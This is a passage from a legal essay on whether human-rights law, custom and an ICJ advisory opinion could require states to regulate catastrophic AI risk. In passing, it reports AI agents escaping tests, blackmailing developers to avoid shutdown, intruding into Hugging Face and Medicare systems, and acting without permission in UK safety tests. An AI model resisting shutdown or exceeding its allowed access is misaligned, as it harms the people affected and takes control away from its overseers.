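Two other parts of the judgment would help claimants in an AI case. The Court rejected the argument that Switzerland's emissions were too small to matter. It also did not require proof that better Swiss policies would have prevented the harm, only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing it.

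But the Court emphasised that climate change is a special case. It relied on a broad scientific consensus, and on international agreements that gave it a standard for judging Switzerland. There is no comparable consensus about extinction from AI and no accepted equivalent of a carbon budget. A court could find that a government had no serious policy on catastrophic AI risk, but it would struggle to say what numerical limit the policy should set.

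The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was bolder in its 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and held that the danger calls for an enhanced standard of due diligence. States must use the best available science, regulate companies and keep monitoring the risks. A majority also considered the ban on irreversibly damaging the ecosystems that sustain life to be a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot opt out of by treaty.

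The court was answering questions about the climate and did not decide whether the same standard applies to dangerous technology. A lawyer could make the attractive argument that if the law forbids destroying the natural conditions for human life, it must also forbid destroying humanity more directly. The court also did not judge any particular state, and the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, the main treaty the court applies.

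### Who counts as a victim?

Human-rights bodies generally hear complaints only from victims, so a person who merely thinks a policy is dangerous can't bring a case. In *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* (1996), residents of French Polynesia complained to the Human Rights Committee that French nuclear tests in the Pacific threatened their lives. The Committee rejected the complaint without deciding whether the tests were lawful. The residents had not shown that the tests had harmed them or put them under a real threat, and scientists disagreed about the long-term risks. Someone complaining about a frontier training run today would face the same objection.

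In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the four individual women also failed, because the Court required an especially intense exposure to the harm and a pressing need for individual protection. The Court made an exception for the association, which could bring the case on behalf of people threatened by climate change. In the Naples case, the Court refused to extend this exception to the associations that had joined the complaint, because it had created the exception for climate change. An association of people worried about AI would have to persuade the Court to extend it to AI.

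Strangely, the rule that only victims can bring a complaint makes it harder to complain about a danger to everyone than about a danger to a few households. But without the rule, courts would be reviewing government policy in the abstract. The duty can exist even when no one qualifies as a victim.

In *Due Regard for Future Generations?*, Foster (2024) argues that international law already recognises the interests of future generations, through the ideas of sustainable development and fairness between generations. She accepts that these interests may only be soft law, but thinks that states must still give them due regard and, at a minimum, avoid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on them. She writes about the climate and relies mainly on the no-harm principle.

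Climate change will harm people who are going to exist, but extinction would prevent future people from existing, and it is hard to describe someone who never exists as the victim of a violation. The European Court has also said that a state's duties under the European Convention extend to individuals who are now alive. Many philosophers consider the loss of all future generations the worst thing about extinction, but existing human-rights law offers little basis for a claim about it. A claimant would do better to rely on the threat to the billions of people already alive.

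### People in other countries

A state must protect people within its jurisdiction, which usually means on its territory. Whether it must also protect foreigners abroad from companies at home is disputed. General Comment 36 requires states to regulate activities on their territory, expressly including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on the lives of people outside it. The Inter-American Court similarly held in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious environmental harm to people abroad if it effectively controls the activity that caused the harm.

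The European Court disagrees. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), decided on the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that the other countries' emissions did not bring people living in Portugal within those countries' jurisdiction. The Court feared that a different answer would give states almost unlimited duties to people all over the world.

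The United States has long taken an even stricter position, that the Covenant protects only people who are both on a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues understate the disagreement when they write that responsibility for harm abroad "clearly" extends to AI.

The dispute over jurisdiction matters less for the worst risks. Unlike pollution that harms only a neighbouring country, an AI system that killed everyone would kill Americans too. The United States therefore could not avoid the duty by denying that it owes foreigners anything. The precautions it owed its own population would also protect most other people. The dispute still matters for smaller disasters that strike only abroad.

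### Where could anyone complain?

Druzin and colleagues see an advantage in human-rights law because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints. These bodies can hear complaints against much of Europe and Latin America, but mostly not against China and the United States, where the leading AI developers are based. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States is a party, but it has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints and has declared that the Covenant's main provisions do not by themselves create rights enforceable in American courts. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state, but customary law does not by itself give any court the power to hear a complaint.

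A little-known procedure in Article 41 of the Covenant lets a state complain to the Human Rights Committee about another state if both have accepted the procedure, as the United States and Australia have. Australia could therefore allege that the United States is failing to protect people from dangerous AI. The Committee could only offer to help the two states reach a settlement and write a report, and governments have avoided the procedure for decades because they don't want others to use it against them. The Committee can also ask about AI when it reviews the reports that every party must submit on its human-rights record.

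### What the duty would require at a minimum

If the duty exists, a state that hosts a company training frontier models would have to regulate it. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others, but the cases they cite give a fairly clear outline. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides in a Caucasus town, the European Court repeated that a state must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of a dangerous activity and make those involved take practical measures to protect the public.

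For frontier AI, this would include risk assessments and the power to stop a training run, both of which the no-harm principle would also call for. The government would need the legal power to demand information about large training runs and internal tests, and enough expert staff to understand it. After a serious incident, it would have to investigate and hold those at fault to account. It should also inform the public about the danger. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court found a violation partly because the authorities had not properly informed people about the risks of a gold mine that used cyanide.

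A purely voluntary scheme would probably fall short, since a company could leave it just when its plans became most dangerous. Otherwise, governments would have a lot of freedom, because human-rights bodies let states choose their own methods and do not demand measures that impose a disproportionate burden. One country could license developers while another relied on inspections and heavy penalties. Like the no-harm principle, the right to life does not set a computing threshold.

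A government that builds or uses AI itself also has the more familiar duty not to kill arbitrarily. Druzin and colleagues argue that no legitimate aim, such as medical research or national defence, could justify causing human extinction. That is surely right, but no government intends to cause extinction, so the practical question is again how much risk a government may take.

### The UN human rights chief's warning

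Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" (*HRC63*, 2026). He added that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". He asked the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification.

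Türk did not explain the risk in detail. GDN Online reports that a spokesperson for his office mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and pointed to July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. These harms are serious but well short of extinction. In November he returned to the subject at another meeting in Geneva, where he criticised the concentration of power in the hands of a few technology barons, according to *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026).

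The speech is not legally binding. The High Commissioner cannot make law, and neither can the Human Rights Council, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out. The United States withdrew from the council in 2025. Türk is a UN official, so his opinion does not count as state practice. He did not cite the right to life or any treaty article when he spoke about AI, and by asking countries to agree on red lines he implied that they had not yet done so. He also did not say that governments were already breaking the law, a statement Druzin and colleagues would have welcomed.

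His warning is more useful as evidence of what governments knew. Under General Comment 36, a state must respond to threats it can reasonably foresee. If an AI disaster happens after September 2026, a government will find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, because the UN's most senior human-rights official had already described it in public.

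## Is customary law on AI forming through declarations and practice?

Türk asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, but they might not need a treaty to do so. If a ban on releasing untested frontier models became customary law, it would bind the United States and China even if neither signed a treaty. Governments have issued many declarations about AI since 2023, but these don't necessarily mean that such rules are already forming.

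As of December 2026, the evidence is too weak to say that any of the four possible rules considered here has become customary law. The rules are that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that AI must stay under human control, that developers must test frontier models before release, and that governments must warn affected states about serious AI incidents. These would be new rules specific to AI, separate from older custom such as the no-harm principle.

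### How to prove a custom

The standard guide is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). It calls for separate proof of custom's two elements, general practice and acceptance as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Practice alone isn't enough. The Commission gives the example of rolling out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, which nearly every government does but nobody thinks the law requires. Belief that a rule is law isn't enough without practice either, and the Commission calls it "mere aspiration".

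The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), in which West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the continental shelf under the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted a boundary equally distant from each side's coast, which would have left West Germany with a small share because its coast curves inwards. This equidistance rule was in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but never ratified, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had also become customary law. The judges rejected that argument by eleven votes to six. They had heard of about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance, but more than half of the states involved had joined the convention or soon would, so those states were presumably applying it. Nothing showed that the others had felt legally obliged to use the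 method.

Only states, and sometimes international organisations, can create custom. According to the Commission, the conduct of multinational companies doesn't count, so even if every AI developer adopted the same safety policy, that wouldn't create a custom. Governments' reactions to companies do count, including laws, orders, protests and official statements. Deliberate inaction can count too. Secret conduct can't count until other states learn of it, which is a difficulty for military conduct.

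The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. It must also include the practice of the "specially affected" states, those most involved in the activity or most concerned by the rule. For a rule on foreign investment, for example, the Commission would look at countries that export capital and countries that receive it. The term does not simply mean powerful states. For frontier AI, the specially affected states surely include the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, and arguably countries like Australia whose systems AI agents have broken into. A custom about training frontier models would be very hard to prove from the practice of 190 countries that don't train any.

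A state can exempt itself from a new customary rule by objecting while the rule is still forming, but not afterwards. Such a persistent objector must state its objection clearly, make it known to other states and repeat it whenever silence would suggest that it had given up. In a 1951 fishing dispute with Norway, Britain argued that a bay wider than ten miles could not be closed off as national waters. The International Court of Justice found that states had adopted too many different limits for ten miles to be a general rule, and added that the rule would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission* (Green) calls the doctrine well known but controversial. The doctrine might matter less for AI, because if the United States and China both rejected a rule about frontier models, there would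 probably be no custom for them to be exempt from.

UN General Assembly resolutions cannot create custom, but they can be evidence of it, depending on their wording and on which states voted for them. By 1996, the General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. In its advisory opinion that year, the International Court of Justice held that these resolutions fell short of proving *opinio juris*, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

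### Can custom form quickly?

Customary law can form through declarations and practice. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it didn't ask permission from the countries the satellite passed over, and they didn't protest. Nor did they protest when the United States launched its own satellite a few months later. In 1961 and 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted resolutions declaring space free for all states to explore and use, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 repeated the principle. Many lawyers think this freedom had already become customary law within a few years of Sputnik.

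In 1965 the lawyer Bin Cheng suggested that custom could be "instant", because it consists only of states' shared conviction that a rule is law. But he concluded that the space resolutions had not bound anyone. The International Law Commission rejects instant custom and says that some time must pass, although no fixed period is necessary. Unanimous votes can also hide disagreement about what the votes mean. Ground Based Space Matters, a blog on space law, observes that the negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty seem to have disagreed about what sort of consent creates custom.

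Space is a less encouraging precedent for AI rules than it first appears, because the space custom was a freedom and the proposed AI rules are duties. Both countries capable of using that freedom wanted it, and the others only had to not object. For the AI rules to become custom, the countries with the most advanced developers would have to restrain those developers and accept that the law required it, even if no other country objected to the rules.

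The closest AI equivalent of the space custom would be a freedom to train AI systems. If states watch increasingly dangerous training runs for years without objecting, the countries hosting them could argue that other states have accepted them as lawful. Silence has this effect only if states knew what was happening and the circumstances called for a response, but governments that think such training is unlawful have good reason to say so early.

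### Four candidate rules

| Rule | Is there a general practice? | Do states accept it as law? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Apparently yes, though much of it is secret | Not yet; nuclear states treat it as policy |
| AI stays under human control | Unclear, because states haven't defined control | Not yet |
| Developers test frontier models before release | Growing, but few duties are binding | No; the United States calls its scheme voluntary |
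| Governments warn affected states of serious AI incidents | Very little | Not for AI specifically, though an older duty to warn helps |

### Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons

The AI rule closest to becoming customary law is that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain describe a similar commitment as their long-standing policy. No government is known to have given an AI system the power to launch a nuclear weapon.

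Nuclear-armed states all appear to keep humans in charge of their nuclear weapons, but outsiders know little about how nuclear command works in Russia or North Korea. A government might also keep humans in charge only because it doesn't trust the software, and a practice counts toward customary law only when states believe the law requires it.

The General Assembly tried to strengthen the rule in December 2025. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, every nuclear-armed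 state either opposed the resolution or abstained. These are the specially affected states, so by the reasoning of the 1996 opinion the resolution is poor evidence of custom.

Three of the states that voted against the text had already endorsed human control, so a vote against it does not show that a state wants machines to decide. These three may have objected to other parts of the text, which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use and urges nuclear states to publish their doctrines on AI. But a state that supports a principle as its own policy and votes against a UN demand for it has not accepted the principle as law.

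Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

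A spoken agreement can still be evidence, since the International Law Commission counts verbal acts as practice and public statements as signs of what a state considers law. But nobody can check exactly what the leaders agreed. Being "involved" in a decision could mean much less than making it, and it is unclear whether the two sides were talking about nuclear weapons at all. The 2024 sentence is better evidence because the General Assembly could quote it, but it affirmed a need, not a legal duty. If Trump had repeated it in writing, he would have shown that the American position survived a change of president.

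To turn this practice into law, the nuclear-armed states would have to say that international law requires human control. They could do this in their published doctrines, when they explain their votes at the UN, or by protesting in legal terms if one of them began to automate the decision to launch. They might not need other states to join them, because custom can exist among a limited number of states. In 1960 the International Court of Justice accepted a custom between only India and Portugal on passage to Portuguese enclaves. A custom among the nine nuclear powers would cover every state that has nuclear weapons today.

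### AI stays under human control

Governments have endorsed the broader principle of human control over AI more often, but it is harder to turn into a rule. The European Union and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in November 2023. Computer Weekly describes it as a shared approach to the risks and a commitment to cooperate more closely. In promising to cooperate, the signatories did not promise to keep AI under control or say that the law already requires it. Support has also been unsteady. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025.

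The strongest text so far is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It declares that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish report, counted 26 countries four days after the launch.

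The Call carries more weight than a minister's offhand remark because so many senior politicians signed it, but it doesn't present human control as an existing legal duty. Its "must" can express a moral or political demand. It asks UN members to "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, a step governments take when they think standards are missing. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China did not sign.

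The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by the head of an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI. This probably doesn't make the United States a persistent objector to human control, because an objector has to reject the particular rule unambiguously, and a government can oppose an international regulator and still agree that humans should control AI. But the speech makes it harder to argue that the United States accepts a legal duty here. China seems more favourable to human control. According to its account of the Shenzhen talks, reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

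None of these texts explains what control means. It might mean that a person approves each important action, that someone is watching, or only that someone could switch the system off. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI could have switched its agent off, but it was hardly watching, since it didn't notice the intrusion for weeks. Most governments and companies already comply if control means an off switch, but if it means close supervision, much of the AI industry breaks the rule every day with its governments' permission. The Court said in 1969 that a treaty provision must have a "fundamentally norm creating character" before it can become custom, and a slogan that fits such different conduct doesn't have that character yet.

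States do not fully agree on even modest points about military AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 General Assembly resolution stressing that international law applies to military AI, which only confirms that existing rules cover a new technology. A resolution on the same subject passed in committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

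A narrower rule would have better prospects. States could agree, for example, that nobody may operate an advanced AI system they can't shut down. They would then have to write this into their own laws, enforce it against their own companies and call violations elsewhere unlawful. Separate talks on autonomous weapons might produce a rule about control in war, but it would not cover a company's research agent.

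### Developers test frontier models before release

The case for a custom of testing is more concrete. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary distributed by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that governments are converging on testing models for dangerous capabilities before public release. It cites EU law, South Korean rules for the most powerful systems, Chinese standards and an American framework that gives the government up to 30 days of access before a release.

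This is good evidence that governments worry about the same dangers, but it has gaps as evidence of customary law. The example from the United Arab Emirates is the policy of a company, G42, so it isn't state practice unless the government adopts or enforces it. The Chinese examples include a research laboratory's framework. China also has binding rules from 2023 that require a security assessment before some chatbots launch, but these mainly concern what the chatbots might tell the public.

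*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers the most systematic evidence. It examines individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. The jurisdictions look quite similar on paper, with sixteen of the twenty having provisions in at least three of those areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public bodies that test models had the power to act on their findings.

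Schwab and colleagues deliberately left out the United States and China, so their survey doesn't show what the two most important states do. It does show that not every other state already requires testing. The EU's law is one of the survey's twenty entries, but it counts for more than that because an international organisation's practice can count as its members' practice where they have transferred the relevant powers to it.

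The United States is the biggest problem for this rule. Its June 2026 executive order calls the testing framework voluntary and rejects mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with Trump on 29 September, also consists of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

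These commitments may make AI safer, but they contribute almost nothing to customary law, however well the companies keep them. Compliance by companies is not state practice, and according to the International Law Commission, a government can cancel the legal effect of its own practice by announcing that no rule exists. The White House comes close to doing that when it labels all the commitments voluntary.

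The best reply is that American practice is stricter than the label suggests. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and a government's orders count as state practice however the government describes them. But the order is not evidence of *opinio juris*. The department used its export control powers under American law, and there is no sign that officials thought international law required this. Domestic laws elsewhere have the same weakness, because parliaments usually regulate AI as a political choice, not because they think international law requires it.

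Governments also disagree about which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, while South Korea and California use about 10²⁶. Like the ten-mile limit for bays, a threshold that only some states use can't become a general rule. A duty to test the most dangerous models could still become one if it didn't set a fixed threshold.

Environmental impact assessments are an encouraging precedent, though a slow one. The United States made them compulsory for major federal projects in a law signed in 1970, and other countries copied it. By 2010, forty years later, they were common enough for the International Court of Justice to suggest, in *Pulp Mills*, that general international law might require them. The judges didn't survey national laws one by one, so courts can be less exacting than the Commission's method suggests.

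A testing rule could form faster, because so few states have frontier developers. The United States and China would need to require tests of their own companies' models. They, or other governments that require testing, would also have to say that they owe this testing to people abroad, and object when another state allows the release of an untested model. If both countries required testing and the EU kept its law, the practice would cover nearly every state with a real opportunity to apply the rule.

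### Governments warn affected states of serious incidents

Several laws already require developers to report serious AI incidents. GCSP lists California's SB 53, which covers events such as model theft or loss of control over a model, and New York's RAISE Act, which sets a deadline of about 72 hours. It says Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. The California and New York laws count as American practice, though such laws usually carry less weight than the federal government's conduct.

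The difficulty is that these laws mostly require a company to inform its own authorities, while the proposed custom would require a government to inform another government. Outside the countries with big developers, even domestic reporting is patchy. Schwab and colleagues found that reports usually go through channels built for other purposes, and that the duties fall more on the businesses using AI than on those building it.

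Governments have at least said they want to share such information. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leaders agreed that a network of AI safety institutes would share information about models and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", as Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* reports. A September 2026 text from the President of the Republic of Finland calls for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". After a summit that month, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That channel could become the most valuable practice of all if the two governments use it and treat failure to use it as a breach.

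There are few real examples so far. OpenAI, not the American government, warned Australia about the Medicare intrusion. Britain did better in July 2026, when its AI Security Institute, a government body, published an account of AI agents that had acted against real systems and people without permission during its tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the account recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. This disclosure is state practice, and it was probably embarrassing, but publishing a report is different from warning each country affected, and nothing suggests that Britain thought the law required it to publish.

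This rule has an advantage over the other three because part of it already exists, in the duty to warn that Albania broke in *Corfu Channel*. The International Law Commission allows lawyers, with caution, to derive a specific custom from a more general one that states already accept. An injured state could therefore rely on the older duty without waiting for decades of AI incidents. But that duty covers only dangers a government knows about, so it wouldn't create a general system of incident reporting.

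To establish the wider duty, governments that learn of an incident from one of their companies would need to warn the affected state promptly and say that the law requires it. States that are warned late would have to complain that the host state violated their rights, not just that the company behaved badly. Australia had a chance to do this in September 2026, but it directed its public criticism at OpenAI. States could conveniently make such claims at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 UN members can take part, and the next session is in New York in May 2027.

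## What would an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on AI achieve?

Governments can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, a non-binding statement of the law, on what existing law requires of countries with AI developers. They don't have to wait for a custom to form or for one state to sue another, and unlike a lawsuit, an advisory opinion doesn't need the consent of the United States or China. It could settle whether the duty to prevent harm abroad covers software, which is one of the biggest uncertainties in the existing law. But if the UN asked early in 2027 and the case took as long as the climate case did, the opinion would come in the middle of 2029.

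### Who can ask, and when the Court can refuse

A single state can't request an advisory opinion. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may each request one on any legal question. The Council has done so only once, in 1970, and the United States or China could probably veto a request about AI. That leaves the Assembly, where no state has a veto.

In practice, a General Assembly request passes if more states vote for it than against it, regardless of abstentions. The Assembly's 2008 request about Kosovo's declaration of independence passed by 77 votes to 6, with 74 abstentions, so well under half of the UN's members supported it. The Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, but the Assembly's 1994 request about nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, slightly less than two-thirds.

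Other UN bodies and specialised agencies can request an opinion if the General Assembly has authorised them, but only on legal questions within the scope of their own activities. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* (2024) recounts that in May 1993 the World Health Organization asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law. In 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. The judges accepted that the agency deals with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but found the question outside its activities because those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is lawful.

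If the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, asked about catastrophic AI, its request could fail for the same reason. UNESCO might be able to ask something narrow about AI ethics. The Assembly is a much safer choice for a general question about what states owe each other.

Even if a request is valid, the Court may decline it. The judges have said they would do so only for "compelling reasons", and according to the Center for Progressive Reform's 2023 commentary *The General Assembly’s Request for an Advisory Opinion from the ICJ*, they had never found any. The most likely objection to an AI request is that it asks the Court to decide a dispute between states without the consent of one of them. In 1923 the Court's predecessor declined to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia because Russia had not consented. If the Assembly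 asked whether the United States had wronged Australia over the Medicare intrusion, American lawyers would cite that case. They would have much less reason to object to a question about the duties of all states.

### How the climate question reached the Court

The climate request began in 2019 as an optional class project. Twenty-seven law students at the University of the South Pacific wrote to urge the governments of the Pacific Islands Forum to seek an opinion. In September 2021 Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, announced that it would try, and spent the next eighteen months building a coalition.

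Resolution 77/276 was eventually co-sponsored by 132 states, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023. The Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* lists Britain but not the United States among the original sponsors.

The International Court of Justice first set a deadline of 20 October 2023 for written statements. Vanuatu and others asked for more time, and the Court extended the deadline twice, to 22 March 2024. It extended the deadline for comments on those statements three times, to 15 August 2024. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) counts 91 written statements and 62 comments, more than in any earlier advisory case.

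On 26 November 2024 the judges met scientists who had written the UN climate panel's reports. They heard 96 states and 11 international organisations between 2 and 13 December, and received 67 written replies to their follow-up questions. They delivered a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, almost 28 months after the request.

Vanuatu needed a question that hardly any government wanted to vote against in public. The American government opposes international governance of AI, so an AI coalition would probably face a vote, but it could still win. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). That vote is only a rough guide, because supporting talks about weapons is easier than asking judges whether an ally's AI policy is lawful.

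### The nuclear weapons opinion

The 1996 nuclear weapons opinion shows that an advisory opinion can disappoint the states that request it. The Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Court answered that using them would generally be unlawful, but that it could not reach "a definitive conclusion" about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided the matter with his casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against the answer did so because they thought using nuclear weapons was always illegal.

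Nuclear-armed states say they keep their weapons for exactly this extreme situation, so the Court failed to answer the question that mattered most to them. A government might likewise argue that it has to train a dangerous AI system because a rival with a better one could destroy it. If the Assembly asked whether such training is ever lawful, the judges might again be unable to say.

The Court did agree unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to do so. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the Court dismissed the cases against them because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

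### Has anyone proposed a request on AI?

As of December 2026, no state, international body or scholar appears to have publicly proposed asking the Court about AI. This is a little surprising, since campaigners have tried many other approaches. The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (March 2026) announced an open letter asking for a special session on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, a campaign with more than 300 prominent supporters, asks governments to agree on red lines. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Pearce, 2025) draws lessons for enforcing an AI treaty from the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals.

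These proposals ask governments to make new rules. People who think there is no law on dangerous AI have little reason to ask a court what the law is. Druzin and colleagues think states already have a duty to regulate, so a request for an advisory opinion would suit their argument well, but their conclusion doesn't mention the Court.

### A sample question

A request modelled on the climate resolution might read:

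> Having regard to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the duty of due diligence and the Charter of the United Nations:
>
> (a) What must States do under international law to prevent significant harm to other States and their populations from the development, testing and use of artificial intelligence by public or private actors under their jurisdiction or control, including harm that is uncertain but potentially catastrophic?
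>
> (b) What are the legal consequences for a State that breaches these obligations, whether or not harm has occurred?

The question in part (a) is what obligations states have, which presupposes that they have some. If the question were instead whether international law prohibits training superintelligent AI, the judges would probably look for a specific prohibition and not find one. In 1996 the Court found, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaties nor custom contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. Governments that host AI developers would welcome a similar finding about AI and quote it.

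The question includes the words "development, testing" because the greatest danger might arise before a company releases anything. To support this wording, the sponsors could cite the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Without the phrase "public or private actors", the judges could focus their answer on governments' own systems, although in the climate case they considered private emissions without being prompted to.

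Including the phrase "uncertain but potentially catastrophic" is risky because it would push the judges to decide whether precaution applies outside environmental law, and they might decide that it doesn't. Without it, the sponsors could get a clear answer about hacking but nothing useful about extinction.

The climate request asked about states that "have caused significant harm". With that wording, the Court could say little about a reckless training run that happened to cause no harm, so part (b) of the sample also covers breaches that have not yet hurt anyone.

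The sample question doesn't mention the United States or China, which would help it win votes but make the answer more general. Papadaki describes how the Court came to give a general answer in the climate case. The Assembly had asked about the consequences for states that cause harm, particularly to small islands. The Court interpreted this broadly and explained the rules for states in general, without saying which states had broken them. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf objected that the Court had in effect rewritten the question. Two other judges compared parts of the opinion to pronouncements of the oracle at Delphi.

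Sponsors who want to know the duties of the countries with the most advanced AI developers should ask about them explicitly. Doing so would probably lose some votes, and the Court might still answer in general terms. Asking for a computing threshold would be pointless because the Court, as it repeated in the climate opinion, "states the existing law and does not legislate".

### What states would gain

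The clearest benefit of an advisory opinion would be an authoritative answer on whether the no-harm principle applies to software. One paragraph from the Court could settle the question for most practical purposes. In the meantime, the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* considers what the climate opinion's reasoning on due diligence means for cyber operations.

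The proceedings would also produce evidence of customary law on AI, which is hard to prove partly because governments almost never say what they think the law requires. A request for an opinion would invite every UN member to do so in writing. The United States and China both filed statements in the climate case, although as large emitters they had good reason to dislike the question. If eighty governments told the Court that states must control dangerous AI developers, that would be better evidence of *opinio juris* than all the summit declarations since 2023. The risk is that the governments that matter most would say the opposite and begin to build a record as persistent objectors.

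The Assembly can add to this evidence by endorsing an opinion after it is issued, as it did with the climate opinion on 20 May 2026, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes the resolution as states affirming what they believe international law requires of them.

Countries without frontier developers would also gain some leverage in treaty negotiations. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) predicted that the climate opinion would help low-emitting countries rally support. An AI opinion would let Kenya or Brazil argue that the United States already owes them safeguards, so they shouldn't have to offer anything in return.

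Britain's experience suggests that this kind of pressure can work, though slowly. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain must give up the Chagos Islands, which it had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding, but six years later it signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty.

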